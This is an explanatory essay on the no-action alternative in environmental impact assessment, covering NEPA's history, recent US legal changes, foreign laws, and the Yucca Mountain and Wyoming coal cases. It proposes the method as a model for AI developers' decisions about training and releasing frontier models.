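# The no-action alternative in environmental impact assessment as a model for AI decisions

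## What is the no-action alternative in an environmental impact assessment?

An environmental impact assessment is a study of how a proposed project, such as a dam, motorway, mine or power line, would affect its surroundings. A public authority completes it before deciding whether the project may go ahead. The assessors describe the project, other ways of meeting the same need, and usually the option of not carrying out the project at all. This last option is the no-action alternative, also called the zero option, the do-nothing option or the no-project alternative. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice between training or releasing a model, doing so with safeguards, and refraining. Half a century of environmental practice offers a possible pattern for assessing those options.

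Much of that experience comes from the United States, where the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since January 1, 1970, requires federal agencies to write a detailed environmental impact statement (EIS) before they take any major action that would significantly affect the environment. *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) reports that some trace this requirement to an exchange at a Senate hearing in April 1969. Senator Henry Jackson feared that a declaration of environmental policy would change nothing without a procedure that departments had to follow. A witness, Lynton Caldwell, suggested requiring agencies to evaluate the environmental effects of their own proposals.

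### From proposal to record of decision

An assessment begins with a proposal, such as a highway agency's plan for a bypass or a company's request to mine on federal land. NEPA covers only federal actions, but these include private projects that need federal money or a federal permit.

The agency first decides how much study the proposal needs. Some kinds of action normally have no significant effect on the environment, and agencies exempt them in advance through categorical exclusions. Other proposals need either a short document, called an environmental assessment, or a longer environmental impact statement (EIS). The term "environmental assessment" refers here to one American document, not to environmental impact assessment in general. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026) that restates the law, an agency writes this document when it expects no significant effects or does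 not know whether there will be any. The agency then either publishes a finding of no significant impact, which ends the review, or prepares a full EIS. Full statements are rare. The Congressional Research Service counted 543 filed in 2008, including drafts and supplements, and the vast majority of federal actions got an environmental assessment or an exclusion.

For a full EIS, the agency publishes a notice of intent and invites comments on what the study should cover. It also writes a statement of purpose and need, which sets out what the project is for and determines which alternatives count as reasonable. A railway might qualify if the purpose is to shorten the journey between two towns, but not if it is to build a four-lane road between them. In comments on the Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), some critics objected that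 the department's new handbook lets a private applicant's goals inform the purpose and need, which they thought would exclude good alternatives. The department answered that its officials must consider those goals but need not adopt them.

The agency next considers alternatives. *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981) is the classic explanation of this step. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), which NEPA created within the Executive Office of the President, compiled the answers after meetings with officials around the country. It described the section on alternatives as the heart of the EIS. CEQ considered an alternative reasonable if it was technically and economically practical, whether or not the applicant liked it. When the possibilities were endless, the agency could study a range of examples. For a plan to protect wilderness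 in a national forest, it might study setting aside 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 or 100 percent of the land. The agency had to analyze each alternative in about as much depth as the proposal itself.

The agency then works out the environmental effects of every alternative, including unavoidable harm and irreversible commitments of resources. One part of the EIS contains the scientific detail, and another contains a concise comparison of the alternatives, often in a table. In 2023 Congress limited the EIS to 150 pages, or 300 for proposals of extraordinary complexity, not counting citations and appendices.

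Under the Council's 1978 regulations, the agency published a draft, took comments from the public and other agencies, and then published a final version. Opportunities to comment have since narrowed. The Bureau of Reclamation (2026), which manages federal water projects, has told its staff that comment periods after the notice of intent are discretionary and appropriate only in limited cases or when the applicant supports them.

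The final step is the record of decision, in which the agency states its choice and its reasons. The 1978 regulations also required the agency to list the alternatives it had considered and to name the "environmentally preferable" one, ordinarily the one that did the least damage. The agency could choose a different alternative, but it had to do so publicly.

### Two meanings of "no action"

What it means to do nothing depends on what is going on already. The Council distinguished two situations in 1981.

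In one situation, the agency is revising a programme that will continue in any case, such as a management plan for public land. Grazing, logging and recreation go on under the old plan while officials write the new one. "No action" then means no change from current management, and the agency compares the expected effects of each proposed plan with those of keeping the existing one. The Council called modelling a forest with no management at all "a useless academic exercise".

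In the other situation, somebody proposes a new project, such as a mine or a railway, and "no action" means the project does not take place. The agency compares the future with the project to the future without it, allowing for anything other people would predictably do instead.

The Council has since withdrawn the guidance. It repealed its NEPA regulations in 2025 and, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, withdrew 18 guidance memos in June 2026, saying that many were obsolete or inconsistent with current law or policy. The Department of Energy's *Notification of Withdrawal of Certain CEQ Guidance Documents* (2026) adds that the Council will review whether to update, replace or abandon them. It is now somewhat uncertain how far federal law still requires a no-action alternative. However, both definitions are binding in California, which has its own environmental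 assessment law. Under section 15126.6 of title 14 of the California Code of Regulations, the "no project" alternative to revising a plan or an ongoing operation is to continue the existing one, and the alternative to a development on a particular site is not to build it.

### What the comparison is for

The Council gave two reasons for including the no-action alternative. The more familiar one is that it gives decision-makers a benchmark for judging the size of the other options' effects. For example, a hypothetical town wants a bypass because heavy traffic noise troubles 700 homes along its main street. The direct route would cross a wetland, and a longer route would curve around most of it.

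| | Road as proposed | Rerouted road | No road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wetland destroyed | 12 hectares | 2 hectares | None |
| Farmland taken | 30 hectares | 45 hectares | None |
| Homes with heavy traffic noise in 2040 | 150 | 200 | 900 |
| Construction cost | $80 million | $110 million | None |

The rerouted road is a mitigated alternative, meaning the project with changes that reduce its harm. If the table listed only the two roads, a reader would learn that rerouting saves ten hectares of wetland in exchange for an extra $30 million and 15 hectares of farmland. The rerouted road would look like the option that protects the wetland, although it destroys two hectares that would survive if neither road were built.

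The "no road" column also helps the case for building. Traffic is growing, so without a bypass the number of noisy homes rises from 700 to 900. Measured against today, the proposed road relieves 550 homes. Measured against the future without it, the figure is 750. That expected future is the baseline in the sense that matters for the no-action alternative, and it can differ a good deal from the present. (California's regulators use the word differently. They generally judge whether an effect is significant against existing conditions, which they call the baseline, and make the comparison with the no-project future separately.)

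Building nothing is often the least damaging choice for the local environment, but an assessment that ended there would not help anyone choose between two proposed roads. California therefore requires assessors who rank "no project" first to also name the least damaging of the remaining options.

The Council's other reason for requiring agencies to study "no action" is that someone who reads the assessment may be able to choose an option the agency can't. Officials had asked whether they needed to study "no action" even when a court or Congress had ordered them to act. The Council said they did, because the analysis would inform the President, Congress and the public, and Congress can change its mind. For the same reason, the Council insisted that agencies study other reasonable options beyond what Congress had approved or funded, since an EIS might become the basis for changing that approval.

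### Procedural and substantive duties

NEPA does not require an agency to choose the least harmful option. It imposes a procedural duty to study and disclose environmental effects, but no substantive duty to refuse or change a project that fails some test. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that agencies must take a "hard look" at environmental consequences but need not rank them above other concerns, and in 1989 that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed, rather than unwise, agency action". In guidance to federal agencies, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), the Council's chairman, Katherine Scarlett, also calls NEPA "a purely procedural statute". The agency in the example could find that having no road is best for the environment, publish that finding, and still build the road through the wetland.

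No federal agency enforces NEPA's review requirements, but they can still have force because people who think an EIS is inadequate can sue, and a lawsuit can delay a project for a long time. Critics of the Act see these delays as its main effect, while others reply that agencies get sued when they skip steps. In May 2025, the Supreme Court largely sided with the critics. According to Scarlett, the justices complained that a modest procedural requirement had become a "substantive roadblock", and they told lower courts to defer to agencies' reasonable judgments about what to study.

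European Union law on protected habitats imposes a substantive duty on authorities to refuse a project if they cannot rule out harm to a protected site, unless no alternative exists and an overriding public interest requires the project. An available alternative can therefore stop a project under EU law, whereas NEPA requires the agency only to describe it.

### The decisions an AI developer faces

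A company that trains an AI model with its own money on its own computers is not taking a federal action, so NEPA does not ordinarily apply to the model. NEPA's method might still be applied, most obviously to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that exists when they are trained. A developer makes at least three decisions about such a model in which it could choose not to proceed.

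An AI company decides whether to start the training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, often for months. "No action" at this point means that the model never exists. Once the model exists, the company decides whether to use it internally, for instance to write software or to help develop the next model. If it decides not to, the trained model stays in storage, where somebody could still steal it or the company could later change its mind. The company then decides whether to release the model to people outside. It may run the model as a service that it can switch off, or it may publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which others can copy and keep. "No action" on release still allows heavy use inside the company.

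Early decisions can rule out later options. The Council on Environmental Quality wanted studies of private projects to start before applicants had finished planning and eliminated every alternative. It also told agencies to step in when an applicant committed money too soon. Similarly, an AI company that first assesses a model shortly before release can no longer choose not to train it. NEPA's requirement to identify irreversible commitments would also be useful for decisions about publishing a model's weights, since nobody can recall them afterward.

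The two meanings of "no action" matter because most leading developers already have a model in service. For them, not releasing a successor may mean that the current model stays in use, with its benefits and harms, just as the forest continues under its old plan. The no-project meaning better fits a company's first model or a kind of system it has never offered.

The result of the assessment can depend on which of these meanings is used. Suppose that a company's current model gives computer criminals some help and that its successor would give them slightly more. The successor adds a little risk compared with the current model, but its whole risk counts as added when the comparison is with having no such model available. If the company compares each release only with the one before it, every step may look small however much risk has accumulated. But comparing the successor with a world in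 which the current model had never appeared would overstate what refusing the successor could achieve.

It is also unclear what counts as continuing the present course. A company that replaces its model every few months might argue that regular replacement is its present course, just as logging is part of a forest's existing plan. "No action" would then include the training run under assessment, and the run would be compared with itself. To prevent this, the rules would have to define "no action" as keeping the current model in service, not keeping to the schedule of new ones.

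## What does the law now require assessors to say about not proceeding?

In the United States, the federal duty to study not proceeding rests mainly on one clause of NEPA. Congress rewrote that clause in 2023, and federal departments disagree about what it now requires. For the previous half-century, the Act did not mention the no-action alternative. Judges and the Council on Environmental Quality inferred the duty to study it from a shorter phrase in the earlier text, and the Council has now repealed its rules setting out that duty.

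### How the duty grew

The original Act required an EIS to cover five subjects. One was simply "alternatives to the proposed action", wording preserved in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of national environmental policy*. Congress did not say whether taking no action counted as an alternative. In a separate provision, it told agencies to "study, develop, and describe" appropriate alternatives when a proposal involved unresolved conflicts over the use of resources.

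The Congressional Research Service recounts that departments reacted to the Act in different ways and that lawsuits began almost immediately. The most influential early case concerned a nuclear power station under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors, had told its hearing boards that they could ignore environmental questions unless somebody raised them. It also would not consider changes to stations already under construction until the owner needed an operating licence.

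In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the federal appeals court in Washington found that the Commission's approach made "a mockery of the Act". Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that officials had to consider all possible approaches to a project, "including total abandonment of the project". He also objected to delaying the review, because a hearing held after the money was spent could become "a hollow exercise". The Commission had to rewrite its rules, but the court did not order it to abandon the project, and both Calvert Cliffs reactors went into service in the 1970s.

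The Council's own instructions became firmer over the same decade. In its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the Council traces them to President Nixon's 1970 order to write guidelines. The 1973 guidelines gave taking no action and postponing action until further study as examples of alternatives that are easy to overlook. In 1977 President Carter ordered the Council to issue regulations and the agencies to obey them. The 1978 regulations contained the instruction "Include the alternative of no action" but did not mention postponement in the same way.

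Judge Wright had left courts some room to overturn a decision that gave clearly too little weight to the environment. The Supreme Court removed that room over the following years, most fully in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), where it held that NEPA prohibits uninformed rather than unwise action. The Forest Service had considered five levels of development for a ski resort on a mountain in Washington State, from no action to a resort for 10,500 skiers at a time, and chose one for 8,200. Opponents feared the resort would harm a herd of mule deer. The Court said the Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it had expected to lose the entire herd, provided it had studied and disclosed the loss.

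By 1989, an agency had to present the option of doing nothing to the public but never had to choose it. This did not change for more than thirty years. Even the Council's 2020 regulations, which the first Trump administration wrote to speed up reviews, kept the no-action alternative.

### The 2023 amendment, phrase by phrase

Congress amended the National Environmental Policy Act in June 2023 through the Fiscal Responsibility Act. An environmental impact statement must now cover "a reasonable range of alternatives to the proposed agency action". This mostly confirmed existing practice, since the Supreme Court had held in 1978 that an agency need not discuss every alternative "conceivable by the mind of man". For a no-action alternative, the statement must include "an analysis of any negative environmental impacts of not implementing" the proposed action. Alternatives must also be "technically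 and economically feasible" and "meet the purpose and need of the proposal".

The phrase "in the case of" is ambiguous. It may assume that every EIS contains a no-action alternative and specify part of its content. It may also be conditional, as in "in case of fire", and require the analysis only if an agency chooses to include the alternative. The "a" in "a no action alternative" fits the conditional reading slightly better than "the" would. But when Congress wrote the phrase, regulations had required every EIS to include the alternative for 45 years. It would be odd for Congress to prescribe what officials must write about an option while leaving them free to omit it, and odder to make so large a change without mentioning it.

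The word "negative" matters most. In the bypass example from the previous section, 900 homes would have heavy traffic noise in 2040 if the town built nothing, up from 700 today. That increase is a negative impact of not building. The survival of the wetland and farmland is a benefit, so an agency that read the clause narrowly could fill in the noise and leave the rest of the "no road" column blank.

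An EIS that leaves out the future without the road would still list the lost wetland as an effect of the road, but it could get the size of the loss wrong if the land would have changed anyway. Suppose that volunteers were restoring the marsh and that the part in the road's path was likely to grow from 12 hectares to 20. An assessor who measured the road only against today's marsh would record a loss of 12 hectares and miss the other eight, which would be a benefit of not building the road.

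Assessors have good reason to ask about the harm of not acting. A forest that nobody thins may burn, and a town that refuses a new sewage works may go on polluting its river. Assessors who assume that "no action" has no effects will miss such harms. The word "including" also suggests that Congress was adding something agencies tended to neglect, without relieving them of the rest of the analysis. On that reading, assessors must cover the negative impacts of not acting at a minimum. If they cover only those impacts, the comparison can only make doing nothing look worse than it otherwise would.

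It makes better sense to apply the closing words about purpose and need only to the different ways of acting, and to keep "no action" as the standard of comparison for all of them. Read literally, the words would also apply to "no action". If the purpose is to carry traffic around a town, building no road does not achieve it, so "no action" would not be a lawful alternative. It would be lawful only in cases such as a forest plan, where the existing arrangements may serve the purpose well enough. Congress would then have named an option and disqualified it in the same sentence, and judges normally avoid interpretations that leave words with so little effect.

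Two smaller edits also narrowed what an EIS must cover. The original Act required it to address "the environmental impact" of a proposal, while the current text requires it to address "reasonably foreseeable" effects. An EIS also once had to identify any irreversible commitment of resources, but now has to identify only those of "Federal resources". Read literally, the provision no longer covers resources that a private applicant commits or the public loses, unless they belong to the federal government.

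### What federal departments make of it

Departments have adopted several of these readings. *Agency NEPA Guidance Comparison* (2025), a chart by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, compares their new procedures. The Department of Transportation requires an analysis of both the beneficial and the negative impacts of no action. The Department of Energy and the Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for building in wetlands and rivers, require only the negative ones. White (2026), an Energy Department compliance officer, wrote in the presentation *DOE NEPA Implementing Procedures* that the analysis "may be limited to" the negative effects, so officials can still make a fuller comparison if they want to.

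The Council on Environmental Quality's *Agency NEPA Procedures Template*, a model text for departments to adapt, repeats the clause almost exactly but changes "negative" to "adverse", so it settles none of the ambiguities. The Council does not seem to regard Transportation's broader reading as a mistake, because in the memorandum accompanying the template Scarlett recommended the procedures of Transportation, Defense and the Interior to other agencies as examples.

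The Department of the Interior, which manages about a fifth of the land in the United States, has gone furthest in relaxing the requirement to include a no-action alternative. In its July 2025 handbook, it told staff that the shorter environmental assessments did not need one. A commenter pointed out that the handbook was unclear about full environmental impact statements. The department agreed, and in February 2026 it announced a revised version that encourages but does not require a no-action alternative in either kind of document.

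The department explained that the no-action alternative is often useful for comparing a project with the future without it, but not always necessary. In its view, readers already have the comparison because every EIS describes a project's effects as changes to the "prevailing circumstances". But this compares the project with the present, so it works only when the surroundings would stay much as they are. In the bypass example, traffic is growing, so a comparison with today would understate the number of homes that the road relieves.

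These documents also differ in legal weight. The Corps issued its *Procedures for Implementing NEPA; Processing of Department of the Army Permits* (2025) as a regulation, though it maintains that the text creates no enforceable rights. Interior's provisions on alternatives are in a handbook. The Department of Energy's *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) Implementing Procedures* (2026) are guidance, and the department reserves the right to depart from them case by case. Whether a project will face a no-action analysis may depend on which department is in charge.

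### What the courts will enforce

The Supreme Court's May 2025 decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* affects how useful the no-action clause is, although it did not interpret the clause. The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, had produced an EIS of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court rejected it, partly because the Board had said too little about the extra drilling the line would encourage and the refining of the oil elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling and held that NEPA does not require an agency to study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, or that somebody else would have to start.

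This also changes what assessors say about not proceeding. If they leave new oil wells out of the future with the railway, they have no reason to mention the oil that might stay in the ground without it. The two futures then look more alike than the railway's supporters or opponents expect them to be. The Court left agencies free to consider separate projects such as the wells, but under the Energy Department's stricter procedures, staff ordinarily should not.

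It is unclear whether the "substantial deference" the Court now requires of judges protects Interior's decision to make the no-action alternative optional. That deference covers an agency's judgement about how deeply to examine an alternative, but whether the statute requires one is a question of law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to decide such questions for themselves, and it repeated the distinction between judgement and law in *Seven County*. A challenger could therefore argue that the statute's text requires a no-action alternative and that judges owe Interior no deference on this question.

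The justices added that a flaw in an EIS does not necessarily justify cancelling a project's approval, at least when there is no reason to believe that a fuller study might have led the agency to refuse. The challenger would need to show that an analysis nobody had carried out could have changed the result, which is hard, especially where the agency was enthusiastic about the project from the beginning.

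### The repeal of the Council's rules

President Trump revoked Carter's 1977 order on January 20, 2025. The Council on Environmental Quality then concluded that without the order it had no authority to bind other agencies. A panel of the appeals court in Washington had expressed a similar view in November 2024. The Council removed its regulations effective April 11, 2025. It reports receiving about 108,000 comments on the repeal, some 90,000 of them form letters. Supporters thought agencies could now fit reviews to their own programmes, while critics expected uncertainty and harm. The Council made the repeal final without changes in January 2026.

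The plain instruction to include no action and the duty to name the environmentally preferable alternative both disappeared with the regulations. The duty to name a preferable alternative was never in NEPA itself. The Council created it in 1978 for the record of decision and extended it to the EIS in 2024. In *Decoding Agencies' New NEPA Procedures*, Martin and Perls (2025) of Harvard compared the successive rules and found that the Council's draft template of April 2025 had dropped the requirement. The later version's list of EIS contents also omits it.

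When doing nothing was the least damaging choice, the old rule required a named official to say so in writing and explain why the agency was going ahead anyway. Without the rule, the agency can publish the figures in the EIS and leave readers to work out which option does the least damage, which a patient reader can often do.

Martin and Perls also traced how the rules treated options outside an agency's powers. The 1978 regulations required agencies to study these options, the 2020 version rejected them, and the 2024 version made them optional. The draft template dropped even the statement that agencies may include them. This weakens one of the Council's original reasons for studying no action, which was to inform those with powers the agency lacked, above all Congress.

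### What remains in the statute

The 2023 clause remains, with the ambiguities described above. So does the older provision about unresolved conflicts over resources, which Congress moved within the Act but did not reword. The older provision may be the stronger basis for a duty to consider not proceeding. In *Bob Marshall Alliance v. Hodel* (1988), the federal appeals court for the western states reviewed oil and gas leases in a roadless part of a Montana forest. The government had written only a short assessment and had not seriously considered leaving the land unleased. The court held that this broke the law, and called consideration of alternatives, including no action, "an integral part of the statutory scheme".

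That ruling rested on the words of the Act, so the repeal of the regulations does not obviously undo it. It also covers environmental assessments, which make up most of the written reviews. In its template, the Council on Environmental Quality tells agencies to discuss alternatives in an environmental assessment to the extent that the provision requires. However, the judges in 1988 deferred less to agencies than *Seven County* now requires courts to.

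Later legislation has not changed the clause. In July 2025, Congress amended NEPA again to let applicants pay a fee for a faster review, but did not change the section on alternatives. In December 2025, the House of Representatives passed a broader bill, the SPEED Act, which would further limit the effects that agencies must study and the lawsuits that opponents can bring. The Department of Energy's July 2026 procedures still follow the 2023 wording.

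### How other laws put the question

Drafters elsewhere have been more explicit about the option of not proceeding. California passed its Environmental Quality Act in 1970. The EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, last substantially revised in 2014, applies to large public and private projects in every member state. The Espoo Convention of 1991 covers projects in one country that may do significant harm in another, and the Antarctic Treaty's environmental protocol, from the same year, covers activities in Antarctica. The high seas treaty of 2023, in force since January 2026, covers the ocean beyond national jurisdiction.

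| Law | What assessors must write about not proceeding | Describe, compare or refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| NEPA, since 2023 | Any negative impacts of not acting, "in the case of" a no-action alternative | Describe; departments differ on whether to compare; no duty to refuse |
| California | What would happen to the site or plan if the agency did not approve the project | Describe and compare; refuse in some cases |
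| EU assessment directive | An outline of how the environment would probably develop without the project | Describe |
| Espoo Convention | A description of the no-action alternative, which the countries then discuss | Describe and discuss |
| Antarctic protocol | The alternative of not proceeding, its consequences and the expected future without the activity | Describe and compare |
| High seas treaty | Nothing specific; only "reasonable alternatives" | Describe other alternatives; refuse in some cases |

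California's law comes closest to connecting the comparison with the decision. An agency may not approve a project as proposed if a feasible alternative or safeguard would substantially reduce its significant harm. If significant harm would still remain, the agency can approve the project only by adopting a statement of overriding considerations. This is a written finding, supported by evidence, that specific economic, social or other benefits outweigh the harm.

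To approve the cheaper road in the bypass example, the council would have to explain why the rerouted one was not feasible, and then why relief from traffic noise justified the remaining loss of wetland. The "no project" option rarely blocks approval in this way, because Californian courts let agencies reject an alternative as infeasible when it would not meet the project's objectives. The duty to refuse therefore affects the choice between a project and its mitigated alternative more than the choice between building and not building.

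The EU directive uses "baseline scenario" to mean the present state of the environment, not the expected future without the project. Assessors must also outline how that state would develop without the project, so far as they can assess "natural changes" with reasonable effort. They need not present this future as an option, because the directive requires them to describe only the alternatives the developer studied, which may not include giving up the project. The authority must take the findings into account and give reasons for its decision, but the directive does not specify when it must refuse a project, unlike the EU's Habitats Directive, which does so for protected sites.

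The Espoo Convention requires assessors to describe reasonable alternatives "where appropriate" and "also the no-action alternative". It is debatable whether "where appropriate" also qualifies the no-action alternative. More unusually, the country planning the project must consult the affected country, and those consultations expressly cover no action. A government downstream of a proposed dam can therefore argue against building it to the government that will decide. The deciding country only has to take "due account" of the assessment and the comments.

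The Antarctic protocol has the most complete wording of the six. When an activity is likely to have more than a minor or transitory impact, its planners must discuss "the alternative of not proceeding" and the consequences of each alternative. They must separately predict the future state of the environment without the activity. An assessor following this text could not adopt Interior's proposal to use today's conditions in place of that prediction, and could not report only the harms of not proceeding. Other governments comment on a draft, but the country in charge is still free to proceed, because it bases its decision on the final evaluation "as well as other relevant considerations". The negotiators wanted a firm refusal for mining, so they prohibited it outright instead of relying on assessment.

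The high seas treaty, by contrast, does not name the no-action alternative. A government may authorise an activity only after determining that the government has made all reasonable efforts to ensure that the activity can avoid significant harm to the marine environment. This resembles a threshold test, which lets a project proceed if its risk is low enough, without comparing it with other options. The test is lenient because it requires only "all reasonable efforts", and each government applies it to the activities under its own control. An official could satisfy it without describing what would happen to that part of the ocean if the activity did not go ahead.

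## How do assessors work out what would happen if a project were refused?

Assessors have to predict how the surroundings would change and what people would do if an authority refused the project. In its 1981 guidance, since withdrawn, the Council on Environmental Quality told agencies to include "predictable actions by others" in the no-action alternative. It gave the example of a railway to a facility. If refusing the railway would lead somebody to build a road and send more trucks, the environmental impact statement should analyze both as consequences of the refusal.

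This rule can reverse a comparison. Suppose a quarry company wants to build a railway that would clear 15 hectares of woodland, and if refused would build a road that would clear 20. Refusing the railway appears to save 15 hectares if assessors leave out the road, but to destroy an extra five if they include it. The result depends on whether the road is predictable, and the Council did not say how likely a response had to be. The company has an obvious reason to insist that it would build the road, so an assessor could check whether it has the money, whether its stone would still sell after a more expensive journey, and whether the road needs a permit. If the same agency could also refuse the road, the road is not an inevitable result of refusing the railway.

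### Two futures for nuclear waste

The Department of Energy had to forecast much further ahead in the EIS it completed in February 2002 for a repository under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The department planned to bury about 70,000 tonnes of spent reactor fuel and other highly radioactive waste there. If the government refused the project, the waste would stay at 72 commercial and five federal sites around the country, so "no action" meant storing it at those sites for as long as it remained dangerous.

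Nobody knew how the country would do that. *Environmental Impacts of the No-Action Alternative* (2002), a chapter of the EIS, listed several possibilities. Congress might choose another site for a repository, utilities might move their fuel to a central store, or engineers might develop a way to transform the waste. The department considered the outcome too uncertain to predict, so it analyzed two extreme cases instead.

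In one scenario, institutions guard the waste at the existing sites for 10,000 years and rebuild every storage facility once a century. In the other, they guard it for about 100 years and then abandon the sites. The concrete cracks, the steel containers corrode, and rain washes radioactive material into rivers and groundwater. The department chose 100 years because federal rules on radioactive waste generally do not let planners count on institutions for longer than that. It called both scenarios unlikely but thought they showed the range of possible harm.

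Another chapter, *Proposed Action and No-Action Alternative* (2002), contains the department's comparison. The costs are in 2001 dollars.

| | Repository | No action, waste guarded for 10,000 years | No action, control lapses after about 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in the early period | $43–57 billion | $56–61 billion | $56–61 billion |
| Cost after that | Very low | $519–572 million a year | None |
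| Deaths in the early period | 24–38 | 25 | 25 |
| Deaths over 10,000 years | 24–38 | About 1,120 | About 3,325 |
| Main cause of later deaths | Almost none expected | Road and workplace accidents | Cancer from drinking water |

The early period is the first century for no action. For the repository it lasts until closure, which could take more than 300 years.

In the early period, the repository causes about as many deaths as no action, or slightly more, and costs about the same or slightly less. An official who looked only a century ahead would have found no strong reason in these figures to build it.

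In both scenarios, the repository causes far fewer deaths over 10,000 years than no action, but the scenarios differ in the size of that gap and in who is harmed. If institutions guard the waste, radiation kills about 13 people after the first century, while about 760 die in traffic, mostly while commuting or moving materials, and another 320 die in accidents at work. If institutions abandon the waste, the victims are members of the public, many of them living along the Mississippi and its tributaries thousands of years from now.

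The choice of scenario affects the cost even more. Guarding the waste for the full period would cost more than $5 trillion, roughly a hundred times as much as the repository. Abandoning it would cost about the same as the repository, because spending would stop after the first century. Judged mainly on public spending, the case for the repository is therefore overwhelming in the first scenario and weak in the second. Abandonment looks cheap only because the department did not put a price on the deaths or the polluted water.

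How much weight to give the 3,300 cancer deaths is also debatable. The department spread them over the 3.9 billion people who would live along the affected rivers during the period, about 900 million of whom would die of cancer anyway. That is about 24 extra deaths every 70 years. But the harm would be much more severe close to the sites. People living beside a ruined store could receive a fatal dose of radiation, and contamination could reach more than 20 major waterways that supply water to 31 million people.

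For all these figures, the department assumed that technology and habits would stay as they are today for 10,000 years. It had no better basis for a forecast, and it used similar assumptions for the repository. But the estimate of 760 traffic deaths essentially extends today's accident rates over 9,900 years. If travel became ten times safer, about 76 people would die instead. A cure for cancer would prevent most of the deaths in the other scenario.

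The department also made several choices that reduced the estimated harm of no action. It projected the population around the repository to 2035 but generally used 1990 figures for the existing sites. It studied up to 300 years of active control at the repository but only 100 at the existing sites, although a longer period would have raised the early harm there by up to three times. The department said it "did not want to appear to overstate" the effects of no action. This caution was sensible for an agency that hoped to build the repository, and it makes the repository's long-term advantage more credible. But the two early-period columns are not strictly comparable, so their near equality is less informative than it looks.

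The department's estimates leave out one likely response to refusal. Reactors that ran out of storage space might have had to close early, and utilities might have replaced them with plants that burned coal or gas. The department acknowledged this but considered the resulting pollution too speculative to estimate, because each utility would make its own choice.

President George W. Bush approved the site in 2002, and Congress overrode Nevada's veto (Swift, 2015, *Yucca Mountain Case Study*). The department applied for a licence in 2008, but the Obama administration then abandoned the project. The fuel has stayed in guarded storage around the country while politicians argue about where it should go. This is one of the intermediate futures that the department had decided not to analyze.

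### Coal that others would mine

The Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land for mining, was much more confident about how others would respond to a refusal. In 2010 it completed an EIS for new coal leases in the Powder River Basin of Wyoming. Leasing four of the tracts, later challenged in a lawsuit, would keep one mine open for about four more years and another for about nine.

In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management*, Judge Briscoe (2017) wrote that the tracts held about two billion tons of coal and that the two mines together produced 230 million tons a year, nearly a fifth of the national total. Power stations burning this coal would emit about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, equal to roughly 6 percent of American emissions in 2008.

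The Bureau nevertheless concluded that refusing the leases was unlikely to reduce national emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal. Economists call this perfect substitution. Substitution is the extent to which others would do the same thing if a project were refused, and when it is perfect, refusal doesn't change the total. The argument is also common outside mining, as when an AI company says a rival would release a similar model anyway.

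The Bureau based its reasoning on population growth, official forecasts that coal would remain the country's largest source of electricity, and the many other suppliers. But those forecasts did not cover what would happen if two of the largest mines closed. Demand for coal can grow overall and still be lower than it would have been with the mines open.

When a cheap source of coal disappears, buyers turn to more expensive mines and the price rises. Some power companies then find it cheaper to burn gas or use another source of energy, so the country burns less coal. The Bureau had written in its decisions that replacement coal would be "more costly", but it did not accept that a higher price would affect demand.

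One of its main sources contradicted it. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, had modelled a future in which coal cost more to mine and transport. By 2030 the delivered price was 52 percent higher than in the agency's main forecast, and the country used 16 percent less coal. In a low-cost version, the price was 29 percent lower and coal use 7 percent higher.

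In September 2017, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, which includes Wyoming, ruled against the Bureau for two reasons. First, the Bureau had no evidence that other mines could easily replace 230 million tons of coal a year at a similar price, and it had not examined how much they had, how fast they could extract it or how much more it would cost. Second, the court said the assumption would have been irrational even with more data, because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. According to E&E News, in *Court spurns BLM's 'irrational' approach to climate review*, this was the first major decision by a federal appeals court to address perfect substitution directly.

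Assessors have to simplify, and Briscoe considered when a simplification is acceptable. In 1983, the Supreme Court had let nuclear regulators assume that permanent waste stores would release no radiation, because the assumption had a limited role in the analysis, the regulators had overstated other harms, and the subject was at the frontiers of science. None of these reasons applied to the coal assumption. It was central to the choice between leasing and not leasing, it made the climate effects look smaller, and economists already had tools for estimating how a market responds to a loss of supply.

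The ruling had limited practical effect. The court sent the study back but did not cancel the leases. Companies had already begun mining under three of them, so refusing the leases was no longer as simple as it had been in 2010. The court also declined to require the Bureau of Land Management to use a computer model, partly because the environmental groups had not asked for one in their comments on the draft. The Bureau responded with the *Wright Area Coal Leasing 10th Circuit Court Remand Environmental Assessment* (2018).

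### How a market model estimates substitution

When other producers would replace only part of a refused project's output, economists can estimate that share from how strongly those producers and buyers respond to a change in price. Suppose that when the price rises by 1 percent, other producers increase their output by *S* percent and buyers reduce their purchases by *D* percent. Economists call *S* the elasticity of supply and *D* the elasticity of demand.

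When a project's output disappears, the price rises until the extra output from other producers and the reduction in purchases together fill the gap. Each side contributes in proportion to its response, so:

share replaced by other producers = *S* ÷ (*S* + *D*)

Buyers do without the remainder. The formula works well for projects that are small compared with the market but is only a rough guide for larger ones. The table applies it to the 230 million tons a year from the Wyoming mines, with invented figures for the responses.

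| Other producers' response to a 1% price rise | Buyers' response | Share replaced | Coal left unburned each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% more | None | 100% | None |
| 0.9% more | 0.1% less | 90% | 23 million tons |
| 0.6% more | 0.3% less | 67% | 77 million tons |
| 0.3% more | 0.3% less | 50% | 115 million tons |

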